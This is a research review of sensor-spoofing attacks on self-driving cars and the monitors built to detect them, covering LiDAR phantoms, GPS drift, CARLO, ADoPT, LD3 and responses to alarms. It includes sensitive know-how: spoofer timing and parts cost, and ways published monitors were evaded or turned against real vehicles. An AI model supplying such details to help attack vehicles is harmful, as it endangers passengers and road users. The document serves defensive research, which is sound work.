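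Before publishing, Shen and colleagues contacted 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. Synced (2021) reported that 17 had started to investigate and that one was working on a fix.

### Interference on real roads

Interference with satellite navigation does affect road traffic, although the documented cases were not attempts to steer cars. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, satellite navigation showed people in several Gulf countries in the wrong place. The National (2026) reported problems for public transport, delivery riders and commuters in the United Arab Emirates. Autogo, which had just begun commercial robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi, called the interference a challenge and said that its cars compare GPS with cameras and LiDAR, discard false signals and continue on the remaining sensors.

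This is perhaps the closest thing to a field test of a robotaxi under GNSS interference, but the evidence is thin. The account comes from the company and includes no figures for how often its cars detected false signals or how far their position estimates drifted. A safety officer was also on board. Interference that gives every receiver in a wide area the wrong position is probably easier to notice than an attack that shifts one car's estimated position by a metre.

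Some robotaxi services in the Gulf paused that month, but the pauses are not evidence of successful spoofing. Daily Dispatch's *WeRide suspends robotaxi fleet in Dubai as Iran conflict widens* (2026) linked them to the fighting, and WeRide, a Chinese operator, kept its services in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh running. WeRide and Uber had launched fully driverless rides in Dubai by early April, according to Semafor's *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (2026).

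Thieves already falsify vehicle positions to steal cargo. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), an advocacy group's repost of an Ars Technica article, describes thefts of more than $100 million in data centre freight in the US since June 2026. In one of the largest, the thieves spoofed the tracking coordinates, which deceived whoever was monitoring the shipment and did not need to affect how the truck drove. The same page cites a Mexican government estimate, from around 2020, that 85% of cargo thefts in Mexico involved some kind of GPS interference device. Such devices include jammers, which block the signal without faking a position.

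As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone spoofing a commercial robotaxi's sensors. The closest is probably *Incident 853* in the AI Incident Database. Someone in San Francisco reportedly blocked a Waymo car's sensors at night with two passengers inside, who felt trapped and whom Waymo's support staff advised to stay in the car. The attack was deliberate, but it deprived the car of data rather than feeding it a false signal.

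People have also disrupted robotaxis without tampering with sensor data. Fortune (2024) reported that protesters in San Francisco stopped the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and Fortune (2026) described a prankster who got 50 Waymo cars ordered to the same street. Such simple methods may help explain the lack of known spoofing attacks, since someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi has little reason to build a LiDAR spoofer. The availability of simpler methods would not deter an attacker who wanted to cause a crash.

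## How does a monitor recognise manipulated sensor data?

A monitor recognises manipulated sensor data by comparing them with something else. It may compare a returning pulse with the one the sensor sent out, a detected object with what is physically possible, one frame with earlier frames, or one sensor with another. Some recent monitors use a trained model to describe what the car is doing and compare that description with the sensor data. All of these methods rely on the attacker not controlling what the data are compared with, and all face some events that look much like an attack but aren't.

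### Checking the signal

Current LiDARs accept the first pulse that reaches them without verifying who sent it, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*. The sensor then calculates the distance from the pulse's travel time:

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

To fake a point 6 metres away, an attacker must make a pulse arrive 40 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. The parts for a basic device that does this (a light detector, a delay circuit and a laser diode) cost less than $50.

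Some newer LiDARs vary their timing, which scatters the false points so that they don't form an object. Others accept only pulses with their own pattern, or fingerprint. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, consider such features an effective defence against injected points. They leave open whether a relay attack, which doesn't depend on knowing the LiDAR's timing, would still work. The road tests by Sato and colleagues showed that fingerprinting also has limits against attacks that erase points. A pulse without the right fingerprint may come from a passing car's LiDAR, so it doesn't prove an attack.

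Other checks measure physical properties of the returning light. Brightness is a poor measure because it depends on the material, size and roughness of whatever reflected the pulse. PyCRA switches the sensor's signal off at random moments, so anything the sensor receives then must come from another source. A LiDAR using this method would be unable to detect its surroundings during those moments.

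Hu and colleagues propose recognising spoofed LiDAR pulses by their Doppler shift, the change in the light's frequency due to motion. The car's motion shifts a real echo's frequency twice, because the light travels to an object and back, but shifts the frequency of a roadside spoofer's pulse only once, because that pulse travels one way. For a car approaching a stationary object at 15 metres per second, with a laser wavelength of 1.5 micrometres, the two shifts are about 20 MHz and 10 MHz. An ordinary LiDAR does not measure this difference, which is one part in 20 million of the light's frequency, but the researchers showed on a testbed that minor modifications make the measurement feasible.

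This method tests every point separately, so arranging false points in the shape of a car doesn't help the attacker. But bumps and acceleration make the expected shift uncertain, and the monitor has to allow for that. If the car and the spoofer are both standing still, both shifts are zero and the check can't distinguish false points from real ones. An attacker who can retune the laser might also imitate the right shift, and Hu and colleagues propose further countermeasures for this case.

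Checking the raw waveform, the full record of the light that reached the sensor, can also reveal spoofing. However, Nagata and colleagues note that most commercial LiDARs don't make this record available. A carmaker that wants signal checks therefore depends largely on what its LiDAR supplier has built in.

### Signal tests for satellite positioning

Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, and a spoofer usually has to overpower them. A receiver can look for the resulting jump in signal power, or for distortion where the false signal overlaps the real one. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods and their weaknesses. In dense cities, signals bounce off buildings and their power fluctuates so much that power monitoring with a single antenna causes many false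 alarms.

A receiver with several antennas can measure the direction each signal comes from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a single spoofer sends all its signals from one place. The spread of directions is hard to fake, but checking it requires synchronised measurements and special antennas that many vehicles lack.

Receivers also commonly run a check called RAIM, which relies on tracking more satellites than they need to calculate a position. If the distance to one satellite doesn't fit with the others, the receiver can exclude that satellite. RAIM is much better at detecting a single faulty satellite than a spoofer, who can fake all the distances so that they agree.

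Cryptographic authentication lets a receiver verify that a message came from a real satellite. Europe's Galileo system now offers it under the name OSNMA, and the US has developed a GPS protocol called Chimera. According to Aldeen and colleagues, the vast majority of self-driving vehicles in use have older receivers that cannot process either. Authentication also takes time. The GPS design described earlier received a message only every three minutes and needed another check in between.

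### Laser pulses that pass through a car

If false points get past the sensor, a monitor can still test whether the object they form is physically possible. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that about 60 false points could make detection software report a car directly ahead, where a real car would return about 2,000. They traced the weakness to cars partly hidden behind other cars, which return few points. The software has learned to detect cars from few points, but it does not check whether anything is actually blocking the view.

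Their monitor, CARLO, performs that check in two ways. The quicker one considers the wedge of space that the LiDAR sees in the direction of a detected object. It calculates:

penetration = points behind the object / all points in the wedge

A real car blocks most of the laser light. If it returns 2,000 points and another 50 pulses get past it, the penetration is about 2%. If 60 false points form a phantom and 540 pulses hit the road and buildings behind it, the penetration is 90%. (The 50 and 540 pulses, and therefore the percentages, are invented.) The slower check divides the box around the object into 25-centimetre cells and measures how much of the box is empty space that laser light has crossed. CARLO uses the quick check for clear cases and the slower one for the rest, and takes about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average.

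Sun and colleagues tested CARLO on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, with simulated phantom cars 5 to 8 metres ahead. CARLO reduced the attacks' average success rate to about 5.5%. It caught about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct. That precision would be lower on real roads, since the researchers added phantoms to every scan. CARLO also wrongly rejected a few real vehicles, but all were at least 40 metres away, and the researchers considered these errors harmless to the car's immediate driving.

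Shadow-Catcher, another early monitor, checks the region behind an object. A real car casts a "shadow" in the point cloud, an area with no points because the car blocks the laser light. A phantom has no shadow, or one of the wrong size or shape. Shadow-Catcher's reported detection rate is 94%.

### The 2021 re-test

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the monitors and tested them under other conditions. Both results looked much weaker. Two of the five researchers had helped to develop CARLO, so the criticism came partly from its own developers.

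CARLO again worked well close in front of the car, but it was hardly better than guessing against phantoms of 200 points at a distance of 30 metres. LiDAR pulses spread out with distance, so an object five times as far away receives about one twenty-fifth as many. A car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres would return only about 80 at 30 metres, so a phantom with 60 or 200 points no longer looks suspiciously sparse. An attacker could therefore start a phantom far away and move it towards the car, and the car's software would be tracking it before CARLO became effective.

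Hallyburton and colleagues also used CARLO against the car it was protecting. They placed 200 false points behind a real vehicle, which made it look as if laser light had passed through the vehicle, so CARLO rejected it as fake. This worked in at least 40% of attempts at 50 metres. The points need no careful pattern, and the result is arguably worse than a phantom, because the car may stop reacting to a real vehicle.

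Shadow-Catcher did worse than first reported even against simple attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues gave three reasons: the original developers had tuned the monitor on the same data they tested it on, used hand-labelled boxes around objects instead of the less exact boxes that detection software produces, and tested only 200 scenes. Against a more sophisticated attack, Shadow-Catcher missed between 57.8% and 90.5% of the phantoms, depending on which of four camera-LiDAR detectors it was protecting. It also wrongly rejected between 64.4% and 96.9% of real objects. The re-test used a reconstruction because the original code wasn't available, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a monitor that rejects most real objects is unusable, and Shadow-Catcher's dependence on exact boxes is a convincing explanation for the worse results.

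### Objects without a past

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher check one scan at a time. A second group of monitors compares scans over time, because real objects rarely appear from nowhere. In *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021), 3D-TC2 uses the previous 20 scans to predict where cars, cyclists and pedestrians should be now, and marks those positions on a grid seen from above. If the software detects a car where most of the grid cells were not predicted to contain one, the monitor raises an alarm.

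The researchers inserted phantoms into 362 frames from nuScenes, another public set of driving recordings. The monitor caught about 98% of the fake cars that had fooled the detection software, but only 47% to 57% of the fake pedestrians. For fake cyclists, the rate was 95% with one detector and 46% with another. The 95% may be misleading, because the monitor would probably have flagged many real cyclists too. In recordings without an attack, the prediction labelled only 1% to 3% of the cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes as cyclist.

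*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) works with raw LiDAR points instead of bounding boxes. It estimates how each group of points is moving and shifts the last ten scans forward to the present to build a dense picture of what the LiDAR should now detect. It then lays the new scan over this picture and groups nearby points into clusters. If a cluster contains only points from the new scan, nothing in the earlier scans accounts for it, so ADoPT treats it as a possible phantom.

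False points can distort the motion estimate, because the software tries to match older points to them. To limit this, ADoPT penalises estimates in which neighbouring points move in different directions.

The results on nuScenes are better than those of the earlier monitors, particularly for small objects:

| Attack | Phantoms caught by ADoPT | Honest frames flagged by ADoPT | Phantoms caught by 3D-TC2 | Honest frames flagged by 3D-TC2 |
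|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fake car | 97.2% | 4.5% | 98.3–98.6% | 19.6–20.7% |
| Dense fake cyclist | 98.3% | 4.5% | 45.8–95.0% | 19.6–20.7% |
| Dense fake pedestrian | 95.2% | 4.5% | 47.5–56.9% | 19.6–20.7% |
| Sparse fake car | 85.4% | 9.3% | 53.5–84.2% | 16.3–16.6% |

Cho and colleagues also tested CARLO, which flagged about 48% of unattacked frames and between 48% and 54% of attacked ones, little better than chance. They attribute the older monitors' poor results to bounding boxes that fit the objects loosely or contain no real object. The nuScenes LiDAR's 32 beams, half as many as KITTI's, may also have contributed.

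ADoPT's figures need some caution because the researchers chose different settings for dense and sparse phantoms, in each case the ones that best separated attacked frames from unattacked ones. On the road, the kind of attack isn't known in advance. If a car ran both versions and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of unattacked frames. Even a rate of 4.5% means a false alarm about once every 22 frames, or roughly every two seconds at ten frames a second.

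Both 3D-TC2 and ADoPT have been tested only on phantoms that appear in a single frame. A phantom that lasts longer becomes part of the history of earlier frames. Cho and colleagues suggest preventing this by deleting suspicious points immediately, but they did not test the idea, and it depends on catching the phantom early. In simulations by Hallyburton and colleagues, two seconds of false data was enough to create a convincing track of a car on a collision course. The tracking software accepted eight of the ten false detections, although it had a filter against implausible jumps.

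Real objects can also appear in LiDAR data without any history, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van or a car that comes out of a side street. ADoPT's ten-scan history helps if some part of the person or car was visible earlier. If nothing was visible, the monitor must either risk flagging a real hazard as fake or risk accepting a phantom that appears in the same place.

### When two sensors share a weakness

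A monitor can also compare LiDAR with a camera, since an attacker who fires lasers at one does not normally affect the other. Fusion software makes this comparison without a separate monitor. Hallyburton and colleagues found that simple phantom objects fooled each of three camera-LiDAR detectors less than 5% of the time. A fourth was more vulnerable, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

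Researchers then designed an attack that a comparison of camera and LiDAR detections does not catch. A single camera shows the direction of an object but measures its distance only indirectly. If a real car is 25 metres ahead, false LiDAR points 7 metres behind it lie in the same part of the camera image. The camera and LiDAR software both report a car in that direction, so their results seem to agree. In one example, 20 false points moved the detected position of a car that had returned 238 real points.

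The researchers simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors. For almost every car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a phantom. An attacker might not find that combination, so the actual success rate could be lower. More than 99.7% of successful attacks on the four camera-LiDAR detectors also got past CARLO. In a simulator, the attack made a car running Baidu's Apollo software brake hard and stop in its lane. The physical demonstration was more limited because neither the spoofer nor the LiDAR was moving.

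LIFE, a monitor built to compare cameras and LiDAR, also has this weakness. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test it against the attack, but they quote its developers as saying it cannot detect false points behind or very close to real objects. LIFE converts the LiDAR data into a flat image before some of its comparisons, which discards the distance information that would reveal the attack.

Adding a sensor therefore helps only if it measures the quantity that the attacker has falsified. Radar measures distance directly and might expose a phantom behind a real car, although the monitor would still have to handle radar's own ghost objects. Similarly, a camera and a LiDAR that both fail in fog can both show an empty road when it isn't empty. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the challenges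 that the field has overlooked.

### Comparing position with motion

A monitor can check a car's position using its wheel and motion sensors, which do not depend on anything outside the car that a laser or radio transmitter could easily imitate. Using these sensors, the monitor predicts how far and in which direction the car has moved, compares this with the movement that GNSS or LiDAR reports, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. SAVIOR (2020) applies the same idea more generally by predicting sensor readings from a physical model of the vehicle. PhyScout (2024) instead checks whether several sensors agree across space and time.

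*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fixed threshold can miss gradual manipulation. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the car's movement from its speed and heading. They first set the threshold at 1.79 metres, the largest gap between the prediction and GPS in unmanipulated data. This catches a sudden jump of 10 metres, but an attacker who shifts the position by 1.41 metres at each of 101 steps can move it about 140 metres from the truth without crossing the threshold.

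Their solution is to add a second threshold that adapts. The monitor keeps a running average of the disagreement and a measure of its normal spread, the standard deviation. It raises an alarm when:

|disagreement − average| > 5 × standard deviation

Only readings that the monitor classifies as normal update the average and the spread, so an obvious attack cannot loosen the threshold. In tests on recordings from the San Francisco Bay Area with simulated attacks, the monitor classified 98.4% of readings correctly for the series of small shifts. It classified between 98.6% and nearly 100% correctly for false turns, false movement while the car was standing still, and false standstill while it was moving.

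Mohammadi and colleagues tested 25 attacks of each type and calculated the initial average and spread from 120,000 unmanipulated readings, which is only about 20 minutes of driving at the dataset's full sampling rate. Their "small" shifts are also large for lane keeping. In the attacks by Shen and colleagues, a total error of about 0.9 metres was enough to take the car off the road. An attacker who moved the position by a few centimetres at a time might stay within the adaptive threshold too. Methods that add up small disagreements suit this case better, and Aldeen and colleagues cite one that can detect deviations of a few centimetres in less than a minute.

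The same comparison can protect LiDAR positioning. Nagata and colleagues developed an attack that makes a false wall move back and forth, which confuses software that locates the car by matching successive scans. In simulations, it produced a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall that stayed still. CARLO, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT protect object detection and were not designed for attacks on positioning.

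Their own monitor, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR's estimates of the car's direction and speed with those of the motion sensors. It raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the two differences exceeds a threshold. In simulations on a route that the researchers had not used for tuning, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. It needs no special hardware. But the researchers acknowledge that the weights are difficult to choose for an unknown route, which is a serious limitation for a car meant to drive anywhere in a city.

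Wheels that slip on ice can produce the same disagreement as spoofing. So can a long tunnel with smooth walls, where LiDAR scans taken several metres apart look almost identical. In the tunnel, the monitor would be correct to flag the LiDAR position as unreliable but wrong to report an attack.

### Describing the manoeuvre

The newest detectors compare descriptions of the car's movement instead of distances. Aldeen and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. On each run, the model receives 12 camera frames covering four seconds, along with the changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. A separate program works out the car's movement from GNSS and a road map. If GNSS indicates a right turn but fewer than four of the eight most recent frames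 show one, the monitor reports spoofing.

The researchers trained two versions on 820 short clips from a Japanese dataset and tested them on drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with simulated changes to the GNSS data. Both versions detected all 10 false turns and all 20 cases in which a stationary car seemed to move. Of the 60 cases in which a moving car seemed to stand still, one version detected 53 and the other 56.

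These are small numbers. By the formula for tests without errors, 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The clips also overlap, so they are not fully independent. The closest figure to a false alarm rate is the model's accuracy in describing ordinary manoeuvres, about 95%. Without the camera images, accuracy was still 82% to 86%, so much of the information came from the motion sensors, which simpler monitors also use.

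The method also doesn't detect a false position that drifts sideways by a metre, which seems to be the most dangerous attack for a self-driving car. The car is still "going straight" according to both the camera and GNSS, so the description doesn't change. The researchers exclude such attacks from their scope and recommend combining the detector with lane detection. They also claim that an attack on GNSS and the camera together would fail, but they did not test this, and elsewhere they exclude attacks on the camera from the study. For now, the method is best seen as an additional check against attacks that send the car down the wrong road.

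### Running time and rain

A correct alarm is of limited use if it arrives after the car has reacted. The table shows how far a car at 60 km/h travels while each monitor does its calculations:

| Monitor | Time | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO, per vehicle detected | 8.5 ms | 0.1 m |
| 3D-TC2, per frame | 24 ms | 0.4 m |
| ADoPT, faster version | 0.7 s | 12 m |
| ADoPT, full version | 2.1 s | 35 m |
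| Vision-language model, per call | About 0.5 s | 8–9 m |

The times come from different computers. You et al. measured only the 5 milliseconds that their comparison step takes, and copied the running times of the neural networks from other papers. The vision-language model ran on a server with a powerful graphics processor and used 14 to 16 gigabytes of the processor's memory. A simple rule reduced the load by calling the model only when the speed or rate of turn changed noticeably, which happened in 14% of the predictions. The average time then fell to about 70 milliseconds, but each call still took half a second.

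ADoPT's delay of 2.1 seconds is the most problematic, because the car would normally have begun to brake for a phantom before the alarm came. The faster version retains roughly 87% of the original detection accuracy. Both figures date from 2023 and were obtained on a graphics card that was already several years old. Current hardware would presumably be faster, but the calculation would have to become about 20 times as fast to keep up with ten scans a second.

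There is less evidence on rain. Aldeen and colleagues note that tracking the car's movement by camera works less well in rain, fog, glare and low light, and that matching images to a stored map works less well when the weather or season changes. Neither You and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues give separate wet-weather results for the LiDAR monitors.

Rain would probably affect each method differently. Single drops cause isolated points, which ADoPT mostly ignores because it only considers clusters of at least 9 or 17 points. Spray behind a lorry is denser and keeps changing shape, so it could easily look like an object that was absent from earlier frames. Rain also weakens the echoes from real cars, which makes them sparser and more like what CARLO flags as a phantom. Only tests could show how many false alarms this would cause.

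### Monitoring end-to-end driving models

Most of these monitors were designed for cars with separate software modules, but developers are now moving towards end-to-end models. Aldeen and colleagues mention Waymo's EMMA and Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA.

CARLO and 3D-TC2 need a list of detected objects to check. An end-to-end model may not produce one, and if it does, removing a phantom from the list may not change how the car drives. Checks on the LiDAR or satellite signal, raw points and position avoid this problem because they examine the data before the driving model uses it. ADoPT, for example, could in principle delete suspicious points from the input of any model. But such a monitor may interrupt a trip unnecessarily, because it cannot determine whether the false data would have affected the car's driving.

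Published tests of spoofing monitors on end-to-end models seem to be rare. Aldeen and colleagues argue that their detector suits these models because both work at the level of driving behaviour, but they did not connect it to one. If developers build the monitor and the driving model from the same vision-language model, both may misread the same image, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the image is genuine.

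## What should a vehicle do when a monitor raises an alarm?

The safest response to an alarm depends on which of the vehicle's sensors are still reliable. A car that has lost only its satellite signal may be able to finish the trip using its other sensors, but a car that cannot determine its position in the lane can do little except brake. Stronger responses reduce the time that false data can affect the car's driving, but they also do more harm when the alarm is false. Most alarms probably are false if attacks are as rare as they seem.

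### Five responses and what each one needs

| Response | What the vehicle must still know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sensor | Which sensor is wrong, and that the others can replace it | Discarding the honest sensor |
| Slow down | Its speed, its lane and the traffic behind it | The attack continues |
| Ask remote staff | Enough correct data for a person to judge the situation | Help arrives too late |
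| Pull over | Its exact position, where the shoulder is, and whether the way there is clear | Leaving the road or hitting something |
| Stop in lane | The course of its own lane for the length of the stop | Another vehicle hits it from behind |

Ignoring a sensor does little harm if the monitor has correctly identified the faulty one. But a disagreement between two sensors shows that at least one is wrong, not which. In the GPS attack on fused positioning, the outlier check could discard data from the correct sensor. A third source can show which sensor is wrong if it doesn't share a weakness with either of the others.

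The same idea works for software. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes a design in which an alarm about the main perception module transfers control to a backup module that engineers have verified in advance. The researchers tried it on the QCar, a small model car for research, by blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software. They warn that extra copies of a sensor help against random failures but not against an attacker who targets that type of sensor.

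Slowing down gives the car more time to check the alarm and reduces the distance it would need to stop. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. The car still has to steer while it slows, so slowing down is a poor response to a false position unless something else keeps the car in its lane.

A paper that the UK submitted to UN negotiators in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, distinguishes several roles for remote staff: watching over a fleet, giving a vehicle information while it drives itself, driving it remotely, and disabling its self-driving features. Staff who see only the car's own data may be looking at the false data too, and they may have very little time. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023)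 tested a defence with a recorded GPS attack that produced a sideways error of 2 metres in only ten seconds. Remote help therefore seems better suited to a car that has already slowed down or stopped.

How strongly to respond also depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Let p be that probability, H the harm that the response prevents if the alarm is correct, and C the harm that it causes if the alarm is false. Responding is worthwhile when:

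p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that preventing one crash is worth 1,000 needless stops in a traffic lane. Stopping is then justified only if more than about one alarm in 1,000 is correct, so the car in the earlier example, with 36,000 false alarms for each attack, should not stop at a single alarm. But if preventing a crash is worth 100,000 needless slowdowns, the same alarm does justify slowing down. (Both ratios are invented, and slowing down would prevent only some of the crashes.) A car could therefore slow down at the first alarm and stop only if there is more evidence of an attack.

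### Why an uncertain position rules out pulling over

Human drivers with a faulty car usually pull over, and this is often the best choice for a self-driving car too, because it gets the car out of traffic. But pulling over is a longer and more precise manoeuvre than stopping in lane, and a car that doesn't know its position may not be able to do it.

A self-driving car constantly steers towards the path it has planned. If its software wrongly places it half a metre to the left of that path, it steers half a metre to the right, and the real car ends up half a metre too far to the right. In the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, a car 2.1 metres wide has 70 centimetres to spare on each side and would stay between the lines. On a shoulder 2.5 metres wide, it has only 20 centimetres on each side, so the same error would put it into the barrier. (These dimensions are invented but ordinary.)

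The car also needs its position to find the shoulder on its map, and its sensors to check that no cyclist or parked vehicle is there. If a monitor flags the LiDAR, the car may still be able to locate itself accurately but not to determine whether the next lane is free.

Shen and colleagues rejected pulling over for these reasons, at least for attacks on positioning. They also rejected staying in the lane and waiting for the system to recover, because that also requires a correct position estimate. Stopping in the lane relies on the estimate for the shortest time and limits how long the attacker can influence the car.

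### LD3, a check against the lane lines

The LD3 system covers both the alarm and the response, which is rare in this field. Two of its four developers had also helped design the GPS attack it defends against.

The monitor compares two measurements of how far the car is from the centre of its lane. The software gets one by looking up the car's fused position on a detailed map, and the other from a camera that detects the painted lines. Ordinary cars use such lane detection to stay centred, but it cannot identify which street a robotaxi is on, so highly automated cars generally don't use it for positioning. The camera measurement is therefore independent of the fused position, which makes it a useful check.

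For each new lane measurement, about 20 times a second, LD3 takes the difference r between the two distances and updates a running total, much as the GNSS detector by Sabir and colleagues does:

S_i = max(0, S_{i-1} + |r_i| − b)

The total starts at zero. The allowance b is the disagreement that the monitor accepts as normal, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum. With an allowance of 0.6 metres and a threshold of 1.0, five growing differences give:

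| Reading | Difference | Difference minus 0.6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 m | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 m | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 m | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 m | +0.7 | 1.5 |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading.

Shen and colleagues used the same allowance but a much lower threshold of 0.1, which would have raised the alarm at the third reading. At that setting, any single difference above 0.7 metres raises the alarm, and the running total matters only for differences between 0.6 and 0.7 metres, so their monitor works almost like a fixed limit. They could set the threshold this low because the two measurements never differed by as much as 0.6 metres in the recordings without an attack.

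The researchers chose to check the fused position instead of the GPS signal. Raw GPS positions are often far off even without an attack, so checking them would cause more false alarms. Attackers also can't predict when the fusion software will become vulnerable, so they can't easily make the error appear where the road has no lane lines.

SAVIOR, the earlier monitor that predicts a vehicle's movement from a physical model, did only slightly better than guessing on the same recordings. On one recording with many bends, the model's predicted position was wrong by more than a metre on average after one second, while the attack needs an error of only one or two metres. SAVIOR was designed for drones and small robots, where attackers aim for much larger errors.

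### Braking in a straight line is not enough

After an alarm, LD3 replaces the planned route with the centre line of the current lane and brakes at 4 m/s², the maximum that Baidu's Apollo software normally allows. The braking distance is:

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The car needs about 86 metres and 6.6 seconds to stop from 26.3 metres per second (95 km/h), the average speed in one of the motorway recordings. It needs about 15 metres and 2.7 seconds to stop from 10.9 metres per second (39 km/h).

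During those seconds, the car still has to steer. A simpler version of the response braked as hard as allowed but kept steering by the fused position. On one motorway recording, more than 75% of attacks still pushed the car far enough sideways to leave the road, even though the monitor had detected every attack.

LD3 therefore combines the fused position with lane detection while the car brakes. It can't simply switch to lane detection, because attackers can fool that too, for example with a misleading patch on the road. Instead, it gives less weight to whichever source has recently reported the larger distance from the lane centre. The Kalman filter that combines them needs an uncertainty for each source, and LD3 calculates the main part of it as:

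uncertainty of source A = √(total distance reported by A / total distance reported by B)

If the fused position's recent readings total 4 metres and lane detection's total only 1 metre, their uncertainties are 2 and 0.5. Lane detection then gets four times the weight, leaving aside the uncertainty that each source reports for itself, which LD3 also includes.

This rule can be applied without identifying which source is false. It assumes that the false source will report the larger distance, because an attacker has to report a large error to move the car quickly. This assumption seems reasonable at the start of an attack. Once the car has drifted, though, an accurate camera will also report a large distance, and the rule will give it less weight.

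In tests of the rule, none of the attacks achieved the attacker's goal during the stop. In 4 of 562 cases the car briefly crossed a lane line, but it was back within its lane by the time it stopped.

### 562 attacks on four recordings

LD3 detected all 562 attacks and raised no false alarms. It always detected them before the car touched a lane line, and on average before the sideways error reached half a metre. In two cases the margin was small, because the error jumped to about 0.6 metres between one check and the next.

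These results are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. The 562 attacks all come from four recordings, with each attack starting at a slightly different moment, so many of them share the same road, weather and traffic. The researchers also chose the allowance and the threshold that worked best on these same recordings. Both the attacks and their effects on the camera's lane measurements were simulated.

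A separate night drive of about 25 kilometres in the US gave the same perfect score, with 98 attacked stretches of road and 98 without an attack. By the 3/n rule, that distance without a false alarm is still compatible with a rate of one about every 8 kilometres, which would be far too many for a monitor that responds by stopping in traffic. The drive is good evidence against the idea that darkness alone makes lane detection fail, but it can't show that the system is ready for everyday use.

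Simulations with the complete Apollo software make the value of the response clearer. Each row combines two of the four road scenarios, and the figures are averages over ten runs per scenario:

| Scenario | LD3 | Alarm and braking only | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight single-lane road, two speeds | 0.5–0.7 m off centre, stopped in lane | 1.6–1.7 m, stopped across the line | 7.9 m, fell off the road |
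| San Francisco streets, straight and curved | 0.4–0.7 m off centre, stopped in lane | 0.9–1.0 m, hit the kerb or lane divider | 1.0–1.8 m, hit a tree, barrier or lane divider |

The researchers then tested LD3 on a real, roughly car-sized vehicle driven by the Autoware software in a car park. At 2 and 4 metres per second (7 and 14 km/h), the vehicle's largest deviation from the lane centre averaged about 0.3 to 0.4 metres, and it always stopped within 0.1 metres of the centre. Without LD3, it drifted by more than 2 metres, and the team had to stop it by remote control to keep it from hitting the kerb.

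This trial tested the stop more than the detection. The team added the false position in software instead of spoofing GPS. The lane lines came from the map and the vehicle's true position, because Autoware's lane detector could not provide them in a suitable form. The monitor therefore received perfect lane data, which a camera would not provide on a worn or snowy road.

LD3 also cannot work where there are no lane lines, as at most junctions, so it uses the map to switch itself off there. Shen and colleagues found that only 15 of 1,813 simulated attacks, or 0.8%, reached their goal on stretches without lines, so they consider the gap small. That holds for an attacker who can't choose where the error appears, but one who learned to time the attack would presumably aim for junctions, where drifting into another lane could also do more damage.

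Even a perfect stop leaves the car standing in a traffic lane. The researchers call this "not ideal" but argue that it won't normally cause a collision if the driver behind keeps a safe distance. However, some drivers on busy motorways follow more closely than that.

### Emergency brakes that trust what they see

Many vehicles have automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard whenever an obstacle seems too close, even if no monitor has raised an alarm. A falsely detected obstacle can therefore trigger it directly. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated how false LiDAR detections affect this function and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

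The emergency brake in their simulation engaged when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. This time is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The researchers directly altered the list of objects that the brake received, rather than simulating laser pulses. In 720 runs without false data, there were no reported collisions in ordinary traffic.

A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The simulated car did not crash into anything, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds, which makes a rear-end collision more likely.

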